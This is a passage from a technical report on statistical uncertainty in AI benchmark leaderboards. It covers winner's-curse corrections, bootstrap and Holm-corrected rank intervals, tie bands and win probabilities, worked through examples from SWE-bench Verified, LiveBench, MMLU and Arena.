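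The operator also has to choose m. Xu and colleagues use N^0.9, rounded down, which gives 268 for 500 tasks and would give 38 for a 57-task window like the one SWE-rebench used in February. They know of no tuning rule that works in general, so they tested various exponents on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. An exponent of 0.9 gave errors within 8% of the best exponent's for closely spaced models and within 5% for widely spaced ones, but about 50% larger than the best exponent's for 100 exactly tied models.

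The exponent matters more on some real benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.4 raises the correction for first place from 1.12 to 1.91 points. On all 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined, an exponent of 0.9 gave the smallest correction in the range from 0.4 to 0.9.

### SWE-bench Verified

Xu and colleagues applied RULER to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of February 2026, with 173 entries and 500 tasks. Each entry is a model paired with agent software, and these were the top seven:

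| Position | Entry | Score | Correction (points) | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | live-SWE with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 0.90 | 1–6 |
| 1–2 | Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 0.90 | 1–6 |
| 3 | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 0.60 | 1–7 |
| 4 | live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 0.69 | 2–13 |
| 5–7 | Three tied entries | 76.8% | 0.63 | 3–15 or 3–16 |

The correction for the two leaders is 0.90 points, the average of 1.12 for first place and about 0.7 for second, and it lowers both scores to 78.3%. The two leaders finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of redraws, and the third entry did so in 26.4%, so the benchmark hardly separates the three. The rank intervals are even wider further down the leaderboard, where the two entries tied for ninth place each have an interval of 5 to 21.

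Thirteen entries share the top tier because their 80% intervals all include sixth place. The tier grows to 15 entries with 90% intervals, 24 with 95% intervals, and 29 with 99% intervals.

The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. RULER estimates that the current leaders' scores are inflated by 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases were smaller than that. Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer claiming a record should lead by more than the inflation.

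That is a fairly low bar, because if two entries disagree on 10% of the 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap is 1.4 points, so a lead of 0.9 points is weak evidence even though it matches the inflation. The comparison is also approximate, because the inflation estimate comes from the February 2026 leaderboard and the records are from earlier, when it had fewer entries.

The tasks come from only 12 code repositories, so they are clustered. Xu and colleagues therefore tried two other ways of redrawing them. When they kept the mix of repositories roughly fixed, the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 12 and the correction for first place rose from 1.12 points to 1.20. When they redrew all the tasks from a repository together, the correction was 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank to four entries.

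The version that keeps each repository's tasks together uses noise on the scale of all 500 tasks rather than 268. This alone narrows the intervals, so the smaller top tier doesn't show that the order is more certain than it looked. Xu and colleagues treat the result as a stress test because there are so few repositories. The correction seems robust to how the tasks are grouped, but the size of the top tier seems to depend on the grouping.

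### LiveBench and other benchmarks

The LiveBench results come from an April 2025 snapshot with 81 models and 318 tasks in three categories. The pooled score gives every task equal weight, so it differs from LiveBench's own overall score, which averages across subjects.

| LiveBench tasks | Number of tasks | Top score | Corrected | Models in top tier (80%) | Models in top tier (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
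| All three categories | 318 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 1 | 6 |
| Language | 140 | 69.8% | 67.9% | 4 | 15 |
| Coding | 128 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 2 | 9 |
| Instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 | 42 |

Instruction following has only 50 tasks and no clear winner, with 19 of the 81 models sharing its top tier. Its correction of 3.86 points is the largest on any of the 14 benchmarks. On the pooled tasks, one model is the clear winner, finishing first in 99% of redraws.

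The number of models that share the top tier depends on the size of the leader's margin as well as the number of tasks. Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, has 114 tasks in each of its retail and telecom sections. Five of the seven models share the top tier in retail, but one model is alone in the top tier in telecom because its lead there is larger. On WildBench, which has 988 tasks, the correction is only 0.09 points, but two models share the top tier.

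The correction for first place was more than 1 point on seven of the 14 benchmarks, and the top tier had more than one model on 12. More tasks would reduce the inflation, but slowly. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks, five times as many as it has, to reduce the expected inflation for first place to half a point.

### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues tested the score correction in two ways. In the first, they split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, ranked the models on one half, and scored them again on the other. Because they didn't use the second half to choose the winner, the winner's score on it isn't subject to the winner's curse. They did this 200 times for each benchmark. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. For second to fifth place,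 it removed between 47% and 55% of the error.

The correction's effect varies by benchmark. It reduced the winner's error from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified. On LiveBench instruction following, the error fell from 7.83 to 3.22, so the corrected score was still far too high. The correction increased the winner's error on two benchmarks, Tau2 telecom and pooled LiveBench, because each has a clear leader whose score needs hardly any correction.

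For the second test, they simulated 100 benchmarks that resembled SWE-bench Verified and had known true scores. The winner's score was too high by an average of 1.41 points before correction and 0.21 after. With the ordinary bootstrap, which uses full-size redraws, it was still 0.46 points too high.

Individual scores remain imprecise even after the average overstatement is removed. In the simulation, the correction reduced the typical error (root mean square) in the winner's score only from 1.97 points to 1.55. Most of the remaining error was task-sampling noise, which no correction can remove. The ordinary bootstrap did nearly as well, with an error of 1.62 points.

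Both tests check the corrected scores, but not how often an 80% rank interval contains a model's true rank. Xu and colleagues say their intervals summarise the redraws and do not guarantee coverage for all models at once. This is a serious gap, because ordinary bootstrap intervals did poorly with ties in Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations. Smaller redraws should help, but redraws of 268 tasks out of 500 solve only part of the problem.

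Xu and colleagues list several other limits:

- RULER measures only task-sampling noise. It takes the models' answers and the judges' grades as given, so it leaves out run noise and the choice of judge.
- It doesn't correct for contamination, for developers who adapt their entries to the test, or for those who publish only their best results. The corrected 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified may therefore still owe something to training leakage.
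- When the true gaps are about as large as the noise, the correction can leave some bias or remove too much.
- The results apply to the kind of tasks in the benchmark, which may differ from the work a user has in mind.

The last point matters especially on a live leaderboard, where the redraws can only reuse tasks from the current window. The intervals therefore don't account for changes in the kind of task or the test rules in the next window.

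### What a rank probability means

One of the SWE-bench Verified leaders came first in 30.5% of redraws of 268 tasks, with ties split. This is a rough estimate of how often it would come first on a fresh set of similar tasks, not the probability that it is truly the best entry.

Xu and colleagues showed the difference by simulating two models with true scores of 50.5% and 50%. The first was certainly better, but on benchmarks of 500 tasks it won only 54.1% of redraws on average. If the two had been equal, their shares of first place would still have added up to 100%, even though neither would have been better.

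The figure also depends on the size of the redraws. When the true gap was 10 points, the better model won 96.9% of redraws with the exponent at 0.9 and 80.8% with the exponent at 0.6. The models and the number of tasks in the benchmark were the same in both cases.

Calculating the probability that a model is truly best requires a prior, an assumption made in advance about how the true scores are spread. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) warns that the results depend heavily on the prior, and that the usual continuous priors rule out exact ties. When a leaderboard prints "30.5% chance of being the best model", that figure depends on an unstated prior.

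### An audit of a small ranking

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) used joint redraws to audit a ranking from the same study. Sarkar had asked eight open-weight models to extract the structure of each prompt, such as its rules and conditions, several times, and ranked them by how closely each model's repeated answers agreed. Sarkar then redrew whole prompts 10,000 times, keeping all the runs on a prompt together, and scored every model on each redraw.

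Most of the ranks were unstable when the tasks were redrawn. The model in last place stayed there in 99% of redraws, and the one in seventh place did so in 86%. The four in the middle kept their positions in only 27% to 48% of redraws, and the top two each kept theirs in 68%. So the study could identify the least consistent model but not the most consistent one.

The main weakness in the top rankings was missing data. The first-placed model had usable results on only three prompts, and the second-placed model on 22. Sarkar had to discard 417 redraws because they included none of the leader's three prompts. The top two models had at most three prompts in common, so joint redraws could do little to make their comparison fair.

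Requiring a model to keep exactly the same rank is a strict test, because a model that moves by one place fails even if it is well clear of most others. Sarkar says rank intervals would be a better tool. However, each redraw used as many tasks as the original set, so the figures for closely matched models may look more certain than they should.

The order also depended on which results Sarkar chose to use. Some combinations of model and prompt had been measured more than once, in separate rounds with different time budgets. For these, using the earliest round instead of the one with the larger budget changed the positions of three of the eight models. The bootstrap figures did not reflect this effect because each redraw used the results that Sarkar had already selected.

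## Rank intervals from pairwise significance tests

An operator can also build rank intervals from significance tests on pairs of models. These intervals keep their stated error rate even when models are tied, which bootstrap intervals often fail to do. The operator tests every pair, notes which gaps are too large to put down to chance, and counts:

best possible rank = 1 + the number of models significantly better

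worst possible rank = the number of models − the number of models significantly worse

On a leaderboard of five models, a model that is significantly worse than one other and significantly better than two has a rank interval of 2 to 3, because the remaining model could rank above or below it.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if every gap the operator calls significant is real and in the right direction, every interval contains its model's true rank. The counting step can't introduce errors, so the operator only has to keep the probability of any false significant result low.

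### Why many tests need a correction

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. If the operator calls a gap significant whenever its p-value is below 0.05, two equal models will look different 5% of the time. With five equal models, which make ten pairs, the chance that at least one pair looks different is nearly 30%. Fifty equal models make 1,225 pairs, of which about 61 will look different on average.

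Statisticians call the chance of at least one false finding the family-wise error rate. The simplest way to keep it at 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's correction, which the statistician Sture Holm published in 1979, finds everything that Bonferroni finds and sometimes more:

1. Sort the p-values of the K tests from smallest to largest.
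2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/K.
3. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/(K − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(K − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first failure, and treat that gap and all the remaining ones as unsettled.

Suppose that k of the K pairs of models are really equal. When Holm's procedure reaches the first of these pairs, it has found at most K − k differences significant, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k p-values falls below 0.05/k is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%, so the procedure has at most a 5% chance of declaring any equal pair different. This bound holds however the tests are correlated, which matters because the pairs on a leaderboard share models and tasks.

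Software often multiplies the p-values instead of dividing the threshold. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compares four pairs of models on 546 patients' descriptions. Gemini was right and Grok wrong on 17 of them, and the reverse was true on six, which gives a p-value of 0.035. This is the second smallest of the four p-values, so Holm's correction multiplies it by three to give 0.104, and the gap is no longer significant.

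### The five-model example

Holm's correction at 5% leaves four of the ten gaps significant:

| Pair | Gap in standard errors | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–E | 4.2 | 0.00003 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| B–E | 3.4 | 0.0006 | 0.0056 | Yes |
| A–D | 3.1 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | Yes |
| C–E | 3.1 | 0.0021 | 0.0071 | Yes |
| B–D | 2.4 | 0.018 | 0.0083 | No |
| C–D | 2.0 | 0.043 | not reached | No |
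| The other four | 1.0 or less | above 0.3 | not reached | No |

Only A is significantly better than D, and no model is significantly worse, so D's interval is 2 to 5. Counting in the same way for the others gives these intervals:

| Model | Score | With Holm's correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| B | 62% | 1–4 | 1–3 |
| C | 61% | 1–4 | 1–3 |
| D | 55% | 2–5 | 4–5 |
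| E | 52% | 4–5 | 4–5 |

Without correction, the table splits into a top three and a bottom two. Only A is certain to be in the top three after correction, and D could rank as high as second. To rank second, D would have to be better than both B and C, which is less likely than being better than either one alone, but the counting rule allows it.

The choice of test can also change whether a difference is significant. The coin-toss test gives the 24–12 split between C and D a p-value of 0.065 instead of 0.043, so the difference would not be significant even without correction. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a similar case on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense sentence completion, where the approximate test gave 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. The two tests agreed on the other six close pairs that Kotawala checked.

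### An interval for one model or for all of them

The 95% in a set of 95% rank intervals can be the chance that any given model's interval contains its true rank, or the chance that all the models' intervals do. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes how to build both kinds.

For the one-model version, the operator applies Holm's correction twice for each model, once at 2.5% to the tests of whether each rival is better and once at 2.5% to the tests of whether each rival is worse. For the all-models version, the operator puts every test in both directions into one family (20 tests for five models) and applies Holm's correction once at 5%.

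In the five-model example, both versions give the corrected intervals in the table above. They differ more as the leaderboard grows. With 50 models, the most clear-cut difference between two models has to reach about 3.3 standard errors in the one-model version and 4.1 in the all-models version. The all-models threshold then rises slowly, to 5.0 standard errors for 395 models.

In a table of 50 models, two or three of the one-model version's 95% intervals could be wrong on average. Readers also tend to look at the top models, which luck has helped to rank highly. Neuhof and Benjamini note that only the all-models version stays valid when someone chooses models after seeing the ranking.

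### How many gaps survive on real leaderboards

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, re-analysed nine models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The scores came from Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3. After Holm's correction over all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant:

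- Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o, by 0.8 points
- Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B, by 1.0 points
- GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B, by 1.3 points

All three gaps are slightly more than two standard errors, so they would have passed the test without the correction. Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs because a ranking implies all those comparisons, even if a reader looks only at neighbours.

Question-level results would probably show that some of these gaps are significant. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't pair the models' answers and had to assume their successes were independent. Under that assumption, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would disagree on 19% of the questions. If they disagreed on only 10%, the gap of 0.8 points would be 3.0 standard errors and would pass the test. Chandrahas therefore describes three as an upper limit for paired tests on the same questions.

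Kotawala had results for each question from five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests. Comparing every pair of models on each test gives 40 comparisons. Kotawala calls a comparison unresolved if the test has too few questions to reliably detect a gap the size of the one between the two models, and 11 of the 40 were unresolved.

Far more pairs are in doubt on some benchmarks than on others. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) compared 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of downloadable models, using pairwise significance tests with Holm's correction. The tests settled 88% of the pairs on MMLU but only 34% on WinoGrande, a reasoning benchmark with 1,267 questions. They settled 83% on GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems, so the number of questions doesn't fully explain the difference. Closely matched models are also harder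 to separate. Among the 20 highest-scoring models, corrected tests settled only 55% to 58% of the pairs on MMLU.

With very few tasks, almost no difference between models can reach significance. *PerfArena* (2026) ranks 13 models by the performance of the code they write and applies Holm's correction to the 78 pairs. It uses "tied leaders" for the models that no other model significantly beats, meaning those with a best possible rank of 1. One of its two competitions has only ten problems. Even if one model beat another on all ten, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.002, which is above Holm's first threshold of 0.0006 for 78 pairs.

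The method also works for rankings based on votes. On Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and the site publishes a "rank spread" for each model. Neuhof and Benjamini computed one-model Holm intervals for 45 models from about 140,000 of these comparisons. About half were identical to Arena's spreads, and most of the rest were wider. GPT-4.1, for example, had a spread of 10–19 on Arena and a Holm interval of 9–20. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place by both methods.

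Arena's rank spreads match the rule of counting two models as different if their 95% score intervals don't overlap. For two independent, equally precise scores, this rule requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors of the difference. Holm's first threshold for comparing one model with 44 others is about 3.3, which explains why its rank intervals are wider.

### Subjects, questions and prompt wordings

All these tests depend on what the operator counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini examined this with a version of MMLU in which 15 models had answered every question under 100 different prompt wordings. They took 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and ran the same paired test in three ways:

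| One observation is | Number of observations | Resulting rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| One answer to one question under one wording | 570,000 | Models clearly separated |
| A subject, averaged over its questions and wordings | 57 | Several overlap; three models could be fourth |
| A wording, averaged over all subjects and questions | 100 | Nearly as clear as with single answers |

The average gap between two models is the same in all three analyses, and only its standard error changes. Counting every answer separately makes the ranking look almost certain, but it treats related answers as independent and its result applies only to this set of questions. Someone who wants to know how the models would rank on other subjects needs the second analysis.

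Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that the choice of subjects moves the ranks more than the choice of wording. The number of observations doesn't explain this, because the intervals hardly changed when the researchers used only 57 of the wordings. But wording can still matter a lot on a real leaderboard. Many leaderboards average over dozens of subjects but use one wording, so only the noise from subjects averages out.

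With 570,000 answers, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore also tested whether each gap was larger than 2 points, a margin that the operator should choose in advance. With this stricter test, the intervals overlapped in all three analyses.

The subjects differed in how well they separated the models. In clinical knowledge one model was clearly the best, while in virology nearly all the models were equivalent. On 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three.

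### A model's rank on a new dataset

An average over subjects or datasets can hide large changes in rank from one to the next. In their other 2026 paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini predict the range of ranks that a model would take on a new dataset:

1. Compute a rank interval for every model on each dataset separately, using the one-model version of Holm's correction.
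2. For each model, sort its best possible ranks on all the datasets, and do the same with its worst possible ranks.
3. Cut off an equal share of each list. With N datasets and an allowed error of a, the prediction interval starts at number (N + 1) × a/2 in the list of best ranks, rounded down. It ends at number (N + 1) × (1 − a/2) in the list of worst ranks, rounded up.

This is a form of conformal prediction, which makes prediction intervals by assuming that new cases are drawn in the same way as the old ones. With 51 datasets and an allowed error of 50%, the interval runs from the 13th-lowest number among the best possible ranks to the 39th-lowest among the worst possible ranks. The best possible rank on a new dataset is equally likely to fall in any of the 52 places before, between or after the old ones, so the chance that it comes before the 13th is at most 13/52, or 25%. The chance that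 the worst possible rank comes after the 39th is also at most 25%.

Neuhof and Benjamini used these settings for their published intervals, with another 5% error allowed on each dataset. The guaranteed coverage is therefore only 45%, which readers used to 95% intervals could easily miss. Actual coverage is usually higher. In simulations without ties or correlated models, the intervals contained the true rank on a new dataset between 73% and 99% of the time.

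With 51 datasets, an interval with a 95% guarantee would be too wide to be much use. The method would have to keep the most extreme value at each end, so the interval would cover every position that was plausible on any dataset. Adding questions to each dataset wouldn't narrow it much, because the width comes partly from real differences between datasets.

They applied the method to TabArena, which compares 44 machine-learning models on 51 tabular datasets and ranks them by Elo, a rating based on wins and losses. One version of the nearest-neighbour model has a higher Elo rating than five other models, but the prediction intervals put all its versions at the bottom.

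Two of the top methods, RealMLP and CatBoost, had identical prediction intervals for different reasons. CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most datasets. RealMLP's was precise on some and uncertain on others, and it was more precise on regression datasets. RealMLP would probably be the better choice for a new regression dataset, but the overall intervals don't show this.

On MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini built prediction intervals from 47 subjects and checked them on the other ten. For every model, the prediction interval contained the whole rank interval for a new subject at least 45% of the time on average. A live leaderboard could use the same method to predict ranks in its next window, but only if the operator draws new tasks the same way as the old ones.

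### Which models could be the best

Many readers only want to know which model is best. For them, Multiple Comparisons with the Best produces a set of plausible winners. It drops a model if another model beats it by more than a threshold, chosen so that the truly best model stays in the set 95% of the time.

The threshold for ruling out a model as the best can be lower than for a full ranking, because the only harmful mistake is to drop the best model. With five equally correlated models, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors is enough to rule one out, compared with 2.8 for the first step of Holm's correction over all pairs. In the five-model example, D trails A by 3.1 standard errors and E trails by 4.2, so the plausible winners are A, B and C.

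*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) applies a paired-bootstrap version of this method to six tasks with data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard. When the prompts were redrawn, the model in first place was truly the best only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% sets of plausible winners contained 8 to 35 models and included the best model at least 95% of the time.

The winners may still be good models despite the low figures, because a winner that is only 0.1 points worse than the best model counts as wrong. When dozens of models are nearly equal, a model other than the best one will usually get the top score. The set is more useful than the percentage for someone choosing a model, because they can use price or speed to choose between models that the test can't separate.

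The set can also be small. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) uses a different correction. In every problem but one, this correction gave smaller sets than a full correction for all models. With Arena's votes, it gave a set of one model.

### How the intervals compare with resampling

The main advantage of pairwise tests is that they handle ties. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, the intervals from pairwise tests contained the true rank 98% of the time, compared with 66% for the ordinary bootstrap. Without ties, the pairwise intervals contained it 99.9% of the time, above the stated confidence levels, so they were wider than necessary.

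RULER's smaller redraws narrow the difference, but its intervals still have no guaranteed coverage. On the five-model example, Xu and colleagues' default of N^0.9 gives redraws of 117 tasks and 80% intervals of 1–3 for A, B and C and 4–5 for D and E. Uncorrected tests give the same intervals. Even if the operator relaxed Holm's correction to a 20% error rate, the p-value for the gap between C and D would be 0.043, just above the threshold of 0.040, so C's interval would be 1–4 and D's would be 3–5.

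Long tables make the pairwise intervals much wider. SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, or 14,878 pairs. If two entries disagree on 10% of the 500 tasks, the all-models version can tell them apart only if their scores differ by more than 6 points. The top seven entries were within 2.4 points of one another, so the leaders' intervals would be wider than the 1–6 that RULER gives them.

Only a small part of this width comes from Holm's method. The Romano–Wolf correction uses the bootstrap to account for correlation between the tests, which lets it set lower thresholds. Khosravi and Huo compared the two on the 20 highest-scoring models, halfway through each of six benchmarks. On MMLU, Romano–Wolf settled 49% of the pairs and Holm 48%. Its largest advantage was on TruthfulQA, where it settled 21% and Holm 16%.

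The pairwise method needs correct p-values, so the tasks must be independent or the test must allow for clusters, and small windows need an exact test. The operator doesn't have to choose a redraw size or assume that the models fall into exact tiers, and can use scores with their errors and correlations instead of a full table of results. Unlike a rank probability matrix, the intervals don't show which positions inside them are most likely. For a claim such as "A is in the top three", however, the pairwise interval is safer because its error rate holds even if the models are tied.

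### Checking the ranking more than once

Holm's guarantee covers only one check of the results, made after a number of tasks the operator fixed in advance. On a live leaderboard, operators and readers may check the ranking while results are still coming in, and each check is another chance for a false finding. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models on 2,000 questions. With a single planned check, Holm's intervals were wrong in 3.3% to 3.6% of runs. When they recomputed the intervals at 200 points during each run, at least one was wrong in 30% of runs with an exact test and 51% with the usual approximation.

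Their solution measures the evidence for each pair by the money of an imaginary gambler, who bets on every question that one model will outscore the other. If that model isn't really better, the money can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. The method averages this evidence over pairs to rule out orderings of the models, and reports only what all the remaining orderings have in common. In the same simulation with 200 looks, it was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

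The guarantee makes the method less precise early on. A quarter of the way through the real benchmarks, the ordinary methods had settled up to 8 percentage points more of the pairs among the top 20 models, but most of that lead was gone by halfway. The larger obstacle for live leaderboards is that the operator must fix the list of models before the first result, and loses the guarantee by adding a model partway through.

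An operator who publishes intervals once per window, after scoring every task, can use Holm's correction without modification. The 5% error rate then applies to each window separately, so over twelve independent monthly windows, the chance of at least one false interval could be as high as 46%.

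## Tie bands and win-probability matrices

A list of rank intervals is hard to use when most of the intervals overlap. Many operators therefore divide the table into tie bands, groups of models whose order is uncertain from the data. Operators can draw the bands in several ways, which can produce different groups from the same scores. Bands also hide how strong the evidence is for the order of each pair of models, which a win-probability matrix can show.

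### Ties do not chain

Two models can each tie with a third without tying with each other. A statistical tie means only that the data can't separate two models, and gaps too small to detect can add up to one large enough to detect. In the five-model example with Holm's correction, A ties with C (a gap of 3 points) and C ties with D (6 points), but A is significantly better than D (9 points).

An operator therefore can't build bands by joining each model to the one above it whenever the two are tied. In the example, all four neighbouring pairs are tied, so this would put all five models in one band, although four of the ten pairs differ significantly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, tested the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified as of July 2026. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly, so joining neighbours would put all thirty entries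 in one band. But 194 of the 435 pairs differed significantly without correction, and 41 still did after Holm's correction.

A model can tie with the leader even when a model ranked above it does not. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) compared methods for classifying time series on 108 datasets. MultiROCKET had the highest average accuracy, followed by ROCKET and H-InceptionTime. After Holm's correction, MultiROCKET was significantly better than ROCKET but not significantly better than H-InceptionTime. Its average lead over H-InceptionTime was slightly larger than its lead over ROCKET, but less consistent across the datasets.

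### Four rules for drawing bands

Four common rules each give a different answer on the five-model example. The last three rows use the Holm-corrected results from the previous section.

| Rule | Bands | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The models' 95% score intervals overlap | A B C D E | Very little, because overlapping models may still differ significantly |
| No model is significantly below the band's leader | A B C, then D E | A is better than D |
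| Every pair in the group is tied | A B C, B C D and D E | Two models differ significantly if they have no group in common |
| The models' rank intervals share a position | A B C D, then E | A is better than E |

The leader rule is the simplest to explain. The operator goes down the table and starts a new band at the first model that is significantly worse than the current band's leader. But a reader who sees C in the top band and D in the next will probably assume C is better than D, and the tests don't show that.

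The every-pair rule shows all the test results, but it needs overlapping groups. Statisticians often print these as letters beside the names: A gets "a", B and C get "ab", D gets "bc" and E gets "c". Two models are tied if they share a letter. An operator who wants separate bands can instead add a model to a band only if it ties with every model already there. In the example, this gives the same two bands as the leader rule.

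RULER uses the shared-position rule. With the Holm intervals, A could be anywhere from first to third and D anywhere from second to fifth, so both could be second and they share a band. But A is significantly better than D, so this rule can put models in the same band even when they differ significantly. With RULER's own narrower 80% intervals, A, B and C would be in one band and D and E in another.

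On real data, correcting for multiple tests can change the bands more than the choice of banding rule does. Liu and colleagues split their top thirty into bands using two rules, the leader rule and one that requires a tie with every member of the band. Without correction, both rules gave bands of 8, 12 and 10. With Holm's correction, both gave bands of 19 and 11.

The leader rule also needs a correction that covers more than the comparisons the operator makes while working down the ranking. The leader's position is partly luck, so comparing the other models with it produces too many false splits. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) simulated ten equally good AI agents. Applying Holm's correction to only the comparisons made split the agents into more than one band 11% to 24% of the time. Testing all pairs at once reduced this to 3% to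 6%, close to the intended 5%.

With this stricter version, Dong and colleagues found that the top ten on SWE-bench Verified formed three bands in September 2024, when their scores spanned 19.2 points. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one band. The number of bands is uncertain, since the current top ten split into two bands in 59% of redraws of the tasks. Redraws probably exaggerate this, because each one adds noise to score gaps that are already noisy.

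### New entrants can move old models between bands

Corrected bands can also change when the list of models does. Suppose three new models join the five-model example, each scoring 58% and disagreeing with each of the original five on 18% of tasks. The number of pairs rises from 10 to 28. Holm's threshold for the gap between A and D falls from 0.0063 to 0.0019, so the gap's p-value of 0.0021 no longer passes. Under the leader rule, D moves up into A's band, although neither model has new results.

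Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared four time-series methods alongside every possible set of four others from a list of 19. Holm's correction gave four patterns of ties among the original four methods, depending on which others were added. The most common pattern appeared in 1,876 of the 3,876 combinations.

One proposal is to compare each pair of methods without correcting for multiple comparisons, so that the result depends only on those two methods. This makes the results stable but brings back the false findings that the correction prevents. For a live leaderboard that adds models every month, a reasonable compromise is to correct the tie bands and also publish the uncorrected figures for each pair.

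### Why overlapping intervals do not show a tie

Readers often treat two models as tied if their 95% score intervals overlap. In *If we're so different, why do we keep overlapping?*, Wolfe and Hanley (2002) describe this as a common misconception. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a difference because it adds the two margins of error together. Independent errors partly cancel, so the margin of error for the difference is smaller than that sum. In *Inference by eye*, Cumming (2008) calculates that when the intervals of two independent averages just touch, the p-value is already about 0.01. The intervals can overlap by about half of one margin of error before the p-value reaches 0.05.

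The error is much worse on a leaderboard, where the models attempt the same tasks. In the five-model example, A's interval (57.3% to 70.7%) overlaps E's (45.1% to 58.9%), although A's lead over E is 4.2 standard errors. The intervals would separate only if the scores were about 13.6 points apart, whereas a gap of less than 6 points is enough for significance in an uncorrected paired test.

Narrower intervals solve only part of the problem. Yasenov shows that for two independent and equally precise scores, 83.4% intervals stop overlapping when the difference becomes significant at the 5% level. In the example, these intervals would separate E from A and B but would miss the other four gaps that uncorrected paired tests find, because a score interval contains no information about which tasks both models solved.

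Some operators avoid the problem by testing close pairs directly. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a leaderboard that ranks models on identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, prints an interval for each score but uses paired tests for close comparisons. It reports the top models as a band.

### Why a shared band does not show equality

Two models can share a band because they are equally good or because the test is too weak to separate them. The two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of 500 tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, each solved 18 tasks that the other missed. The standard error of the gap is 1.2 points, so either entry could really be about 2.4 points better.

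Measuring the same systems in more detail can split a tie band. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares ways for people to grade machine translation. An existing method put seven of eight systems into one group, while a more detailed method separated the same eight into seven groups.

Dong and colleagues found the same effect on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. When they counted only whether a model beat the median human, the top ten models formed one band. The contest scores from the same runs split those models into three bands. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, so the pass-or-fail measure discarded most of the differences between strong models.

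Errors in the tests can also hide differences between entries. On SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously passing solutions. When Dong and colleagues used the stricter results, the top band among the leading thirty entries shrank from 23 to five. But the order within bands remained unsettled, and no neighbouring pair became significantly different.

To show that two models are practically equal, an operator has to choose a margin in advance and show that the gap is smaller. In the five-model example, the 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from −3.9 to +7.9 points, which is too wide to establish a margin of, for example, 2 points. Even if the two models' scores were identical, the operator would need about 1,700 tasks to show that they are within 2 points of each other.

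### Three meanings of "win probability"

Bands reduce each pair to "tied" or "different". A probability can express more, but people use "win probability" for three quantities:

- The redraw probability is the chance that A scores above B when a computer redraws the tasks.
- The probability of being better is the chance that A's true score is higher, given the data and a prior.
- The task win rate is the share of single tasks on which A beats B.

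The numbers can differ widely. The prior in the third row of this table is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, so it treats large gaps as unlikely.

| Quantity | A over B | C over D |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw probability, counting a tie as half a win | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Probability of being better, if all gaps were equally likely beforehand | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Probability of being better, if small gaps were more likely | 0.68 | 0.92 |
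| Task win rate, counting a tie as half a win | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Task win rate, leaving out ties | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The first two rows match because a prior that treats all gaps as equally likely gives the same formula, Φ(z), where z is the lead in standard errors. This makes it easy to mistake a redraw probability for the probability that a model is better. On most leaderboards, small gaps between top models are more likely than large ones, so the third row is more realistic.

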